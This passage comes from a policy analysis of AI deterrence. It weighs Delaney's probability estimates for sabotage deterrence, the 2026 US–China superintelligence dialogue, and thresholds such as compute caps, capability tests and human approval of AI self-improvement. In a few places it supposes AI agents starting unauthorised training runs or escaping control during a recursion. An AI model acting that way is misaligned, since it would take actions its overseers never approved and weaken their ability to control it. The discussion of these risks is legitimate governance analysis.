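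The players, at least, responded to gradual advances. But an exercise is a poor test of whether governments would overlook such advances, because everyone playing knows that it is about superintelligence. It also compresses years into hours, so players are told at the start of a turn about an advance that a real government would take many months to notice.

The effect of sabotage in an exercise also depends partly on the organizers. Nobody knows how much a real cyberattack would delay a training run, so the organizers have to decide, and attacks might have succeeded under a rule that made them more powerful. Abecassis acknowledges that his sample is limited. His observation is better evidence of what players choose to do than of how well real sabotage would work.

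Sabotage could matter even if it only slows a project. If recursive self-improvement would take 12 months without interference, attacks that cut its speed by a third would stretch it to 18, giving the rival six more months to catch up, negotiate or escalate. But if both sides are slowed equally, the rival gets more time without narrowing the gap.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney would count that six-month delay as a success for the saboteur. He breaks MAIM into three claims, for the case where the United States leads and China responds, and puts a probability on each:

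1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

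The probability that the first two claims are both true is 42%. Since the second includes a delay of at least six months, this is the chance that Chinese attacks would slow the United States by that much, whether or not it then backed down. By Delaney's definitions, his 25% is the chance of such a delay followed by American acquiescence, though he describes it as the chance of the delay alone. Neither figure covers every way deterrence could work. If the United States decided not to race because it feared sabotage, China might never have to attack, and Delaney points out that not racing could be the best American strategy.

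His doubts have more to do with beliefs and institutions than with gradual progress. He expects China to follow American AI closely, but thinks its establishment may find predictions about superintelligence hard to take seriously, especially since many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to it. He finds the case for sabotage strong but thinks a government could struggle to take such an unfamiliar step. That would change if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, because an attack on a data centre would then seem less extraordinary. American officials made a similar distinction in 1964, when they ruled out an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites but kept the option open in case of war.

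On the third claim, Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did little to back up, so American leaders might wrongly assume it was bluffing. He also expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would be willing to limit its own, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to slow down.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

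In his April 2025 essay, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls on chips, states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced how much of their research AI was doing.

The most important diplomatic step came on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. In its own statement, China called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

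Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) described commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that Trump chose Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

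This does not look like inattention to AI, since two heads of state made it part of a summit and the American government put the word "superintelligence" in the name of three initiatives within ten days. But governments can pay attention to AI in general without paying attention to automated research. A channel for incidents deals with events such as an AI system breaking into a foreign network, and it might not be used when a laboratory's AI systems went from leading a quarter of its research to leading half.

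Tolerance fits the public record better. Neither government is known to have demanded that the other stop automating AI research, and Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord leaves the companies in charge of their own research. Each government may think the other is not far enough ahead to be dangerous, or may want to keep the same freedom for itself.

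The dialogue could also be an early stage of deterrence. Regular meetings would suit the talks about red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They also argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's data centres or prepare attacks on them, because this is already their job. If they are right, preparations could be well advanced without the public knowing. The lack of known sabotage is therefore only weak evidence against deterrence, although a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

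The timing gives little reason to think that the companies' announcements caused any of this. Diplomats usually spend months preparing a summit, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures less than three weeks before the dialogue was made public. A private warning about a particular level of automation, or an agreement to exchange figures on it, would be much better evidence that the two governments had begun to treat automated research as a red line.

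## Proposed thresholds compared

If the American and Chinese governments began exchanging figures on automated research, they would have to decide which figures should trigger a response. Researchers and companies have proposed thresholds at many points, from chip manufacturing to fully automated laboratories. Four questions help compare them: whether a state could reach superintelligence without crossing the threshold, whether economic AI would stay below it, whether a rival could see it being crossed, and how much time the rival would then have to respond.

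### Lines inside the laboratory

The latest threshold is the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A state crosses it when AI does all of the state's AI research without people. The definition doesn't specify how much faster research must become. They mention a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year, but a laboratory could start a recursion with a smaller gain.

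Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast AI improves, not on who does the work. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

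The choice of measure makes a large difference. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but METR's estimates imply that it has made the company's models improve only about 1.7 times as fast. The second figure is too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line, because the same calculation gives 1.4 at one end of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the other.

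The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with 2024–25, when the field was already gaining about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, up from about 8 in 2018–2024. A 1.9-fold rise from 15 adds about 13 points a year, and if AI caused 80% of that, it added about 11 by itself. That is more than the entire 2018–2024 pace, so measured against that period, AI may already have more than doubled the pace of progress. The calculation is rough because it mixes two versions of the index, but it shows that two governments could agree on the wording and the data and still disagree about whether a company had crossed the line.

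A third line concerns human approval. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They left open what would count as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the idea workable after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They proposed two thresholds:

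- **Threshold One:** a laboratory would lose more productivity in software research by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers.
- **Threshold Two:** AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. They would need less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

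Threshold One is lower than it sounds. If half the staff would produce half as much, AI has to make the laboratory twice as productive to reach the threshold. But if researchers often duplicate each other's work, half of them might produce 70% as much, and AI would only have to make the laboratory about 1.4 times as productive. Some laboratories have probably passed the threshold, although no company is likely to test this by switching off its agents or dismissing half its staff.

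Threshold Two is much closer to what a rival would fear, but Clymer and colleagues propose no way to measure it. They point out that a developer can tell when progress has stopped, but not whether a gentle upward trend will continue. They also say a laboratory might never cross this threshold, and they describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

Their most useful contribution to a red line may be the recommendation that developers be able to detect AI agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Such a run is a fairly concrete example of AI improving AI without approval, and a company with good records could find one. But most training runs in an automated laboratory would have some kind of authorisation, so the rule would be better at catching runaway agents than at catching managers who approve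 everything.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Many AI companies already use thresholds based on capabilities. In 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published frameworks in which particular capabilities trigger precautions, such as better security or a pause in deployment. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign, asks governments to set clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone finds unacceptable.

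There is no common trigger. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as David Abecassis notes in his essay for MIRI, lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities, but a government would still have to choose a test and a passing score for each. Tests can also understate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also planned to keep a sixfold safety margin in scale between its tests and the danger point, but found it could not predict capabilities well enough to be confident it had that margin.

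Companies can also change their thresholds on their own. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. By April 2026, the policy stated that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even where the policy did not require a pause. A foreign government could not treat such a policy as a promise, though there may be good reasons to revise rules for a new technology.

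### Limits on computing and chips

A government can avoid many of these measurement problems by limiting the resources that go into AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It counts computing in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, and sets these limits:

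| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters bigger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |

The cap is below the training compute of some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required its members to scrap ships they already had.

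The draft limits training because capabilities, the preferred target, are too hard to predict beforehand. To deal with the problem of intent, states would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A company that broke them to train a large model purely to sell subscriptions could not use its business plan as a defence.

The cluster limit makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At a more realistic half of that speed, they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could reach the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in under five months, so small unmonitored clusters are a greater threat to that limit.

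Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, suggests moving the line further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. He gives no figures for either. He argues that such lines would be practical to monitor and enforce, but accepts that they would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### The six lines side by side

| Line | Can a state reach superintelligence without crossing it? | Does it leave economic AI alone? | Can a rival see the crossing? | Time left afterwards |
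|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | Yes, if people keep a few decisions | Almost entirely | Hardly, without inside access | Probably months to years |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Possibly, if the extra speed has other causes | Mostly, though useful research tools could trigger it | Only afterwards, using company data | Perhaps a year before full automation |
| AI improves AI without human approval | Yes, if approval becomes a formality | Yes, if small systems are exempt | Hardly, without inside access | Unknown |
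| A model passes a dangerous-capability test | Possibly, if the tests miss the relevant skill | No, where the skill is a by-product of commercial training | For released models | Unknown |
| Training exceeds a compute cap | Eventually, if algorithms keep improving | Existing models could stay in use, but not most stronger general ones | Large sites yes, training runs only with inspections | Probably long at first, then less each year |
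| Chip production or concentration exceeds a limit | Eventually, with existing chips or a cheaper method | No | Yes, for large factories and data centres | Probably years |

Several of these answers are open to dispute. The second line has a loophole because it counts a doubling only if AI causes it. A company that doubled its pace by buying many more chips would not cross the line, even though a rival would have as much reason to worry. Removing the condition would close the loophole, but the largely commercial acceleration of 2024 would then cross the line too.

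The one-year estimate for that line is an illustration. In the simple model of automation, a laboratory works twice as fast when AI does half the work. If AI's share then rose by 25 percentage points every six months, about as fast as the share of work Claude led at Anthropic in 2026, full automation would follow a year later. Claude still worked under supervision, and the last tasks may take longer to automate, so the real gap could be much longer.

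The approval rule's effect on ordinary business depends on its scope. Many businesses automatically retrain small systems, such as one that updates a shop's product recommendations every night. Taken literally, the rule could forbid this. A minimum size would exempt these systems, and the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is one candidate, but developers could then split their work into smaller runs to stay below it.

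Capability tests suit expert virology better than cyber skills, because rivals share an interest in containing expert virology, while cyber skills are useful for commerce, defence and attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to want the capabilities that such tests are meant to detect, so a government might welcome a positive result.

The time left after a breach of the compute cap depends on where the cap is set. A state with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could use 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. Inspectors who arrived the next day would be too late to stop the run, but the result would probably be no stronger than existing models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 23 days on the same chips. A low cap therefore gives more warning than a high one, because a violator who has just crossed it is still far from superintelligence.

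Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in service could make the time from breach to superintelligence dangerously short. If states both destroyed existing chips and closed the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A limit on new production alone would give much less protection, because existing chips would remain.

None of the six lines in the table does well on every question. A rival can see an early line, such as a chip factory or a large data centre, but most of what happens in either is economic AI. Full automation is much closer to what the rival fears and affects very few businesses, but it is harder to see because it happens inside a company's software and management. A government could keep its line deliberately vague, but it would face the same trade-off in choosing what its intelligence services should watch.

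### How quickly a compute cap wears out

A compute cap stays fixed while algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate of tenfold. For each rate, the table below shows how much computing the original algorithms would have needed to match a training run at the cap. The last column shows how small the largest unmonitored cluster would have to be to give the same protection.

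| Years after the cap | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at 3× a year | Value at 10× a year | Cluster limit at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 0.6 of an H100 |

If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1's training without breaking the cap after about 15 months. If it improved tenfold each year, they could do so after about seven months. After three years at the slower rate, inspectors would need to monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or right.

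Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing that models needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could weaken the cap with little warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that any deterrence regime is likely to be temporary because chips and algorithms will probably keep improving.

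The table may exaggerate how quickly this would happen under a working treaty. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, which the cap would forbid, and researchers unable to run large experiments would probably make fewer discoveries. The treaty's administrators could also lower the limits. An emergency cut could take effect at once, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

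Scher and colleagues respond mainly by restricting the research itself. Their draft would ban work that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. They think verification is possible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. But a rival's satellites can't detect an idea for a better algorithm written in a notebook. A compute cap looks much easier to monitor than a ban on automated research, but it can't last more than a few years without its own research ban, which would be almost as hard to monitor.

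AI systems that do research make the problem worse, because if they made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, a threefold gain would take about five weeks. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, therefore want to stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development. After that, the treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already does much of the engineering at leading laboratories, so a treaty signed now might have to include those controls from the start.

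### An early warning and a later red line

A policy can use more than one threshold. The draft treaty sets separate thresholds for monitoring and prohibition, which differ by a factor of 100. States could do the same for deterrence, with an early threshold that leads to questions and inspections and a later one that leads to sabotage.

The early threshold has the advantage that it can tolerate mistakes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an alarm raised the chance of a recursion from 5% to 30%. Suppose the alarm led to an inspection instead of an attack, and that inspectors recognised 90% of recursions but wrongly reported a recursion at 5% of innocent laboratories. If the inspectors' errors were unrelated to the alarm's, a positive report would raise the chance to about 88%, and a negative one would lower it to about 4%.

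The later red line could then be narrow enough not to affect most commerce. For example, any data centre above a certain size might have to accept inspectors, who would check whether people still approved large training runs and how often they refused one. Only a laboratory that stopped requiring human approval, or kept the inspectors out, would face sabotage. Inspections would also make salami slicing harder, since the inspectors would record the steps between the two lines.

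Timing is a serious difficulty because Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. A warning at doubled progress would be too late for many of them if it came only a year before full automation. A threshold based on data centre size would come earlier, but the largest sites have already passed any useful level, so it would apply permanently rather than serve as a warning.

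The warning also has to reach the rival, but Clymer and colleagues want developers to report potentially catastrophic risks quickly to their home governments. Those governments could share the reports through a channel such as the new American–Chinese dialogue, but each would have reasons to withhold the most revealing ones.

The two approaches also conflict over security. Clymer and colleagues want laboratories to protect their software from highly capable attackers before AI can improve itself rapidly, so that nobody can steal a dangerous system. But this protection would also make espionage and sabotage harder, and MAIM relies on both. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection against well-financed terrorist groups rather than the most capable states, which would leave a government's best models exposed to theft by its main rival.

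### Objections to any cap, and to anything less than a halt

Some people reject every threshold in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" strategy, which they oppose, with no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that rules would slow American innovation and let China win, that chip controls would concentrate power, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

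The argument that red lines would hold back innovation is strongest against early lines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews in which one participant worried that premature red lines could handicap beneficial development. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that fits a compute cap well. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop a company from training a new general model for medicine or teaching unless it won an exemption, even if the model would be harmless. The argument is weaker against a late line, since few customers need a laboratory to run without people.

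The claim about defence may be true for software that companies update often. It is less plausible for power and water systems, which can go years without repairs to known weaknesses, and for biological weapons, where a cure may take much longer to develop than the disease. A rival that fears losing its nuclear deterrent would also find little reassurance in the claim, and may consider sabotage whether or not American companies face any rules at home.

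Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium because they doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt without verification and the threat of force, since each would suspect the others of working in secret. The draft treaty partly addresses this concern with inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt a violator's project. The two sides therefore disagree more about how early states should be ready to use force than about force itself.

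Scher and colleagues think only a halt would be enough. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and expect that developers will not learn to control superintelligence before they can build it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore want a global halt that could last for decades, while people continue to use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

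They concede that governments lack the political will for this, and propose to start with confidence-building and transparency. Those steps resemble the early warning that would support a later red line, so the two plans could begin similarly. The plans would diverge once the inspections worked. Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually accept a slow recursion under joint supervision, although they think people would probably lose control of one at full speed. Scher and colleagues would not allow a recursion, regardless of how many states were monitoring it, until researchers had succeeded for years in making AI systems safe.
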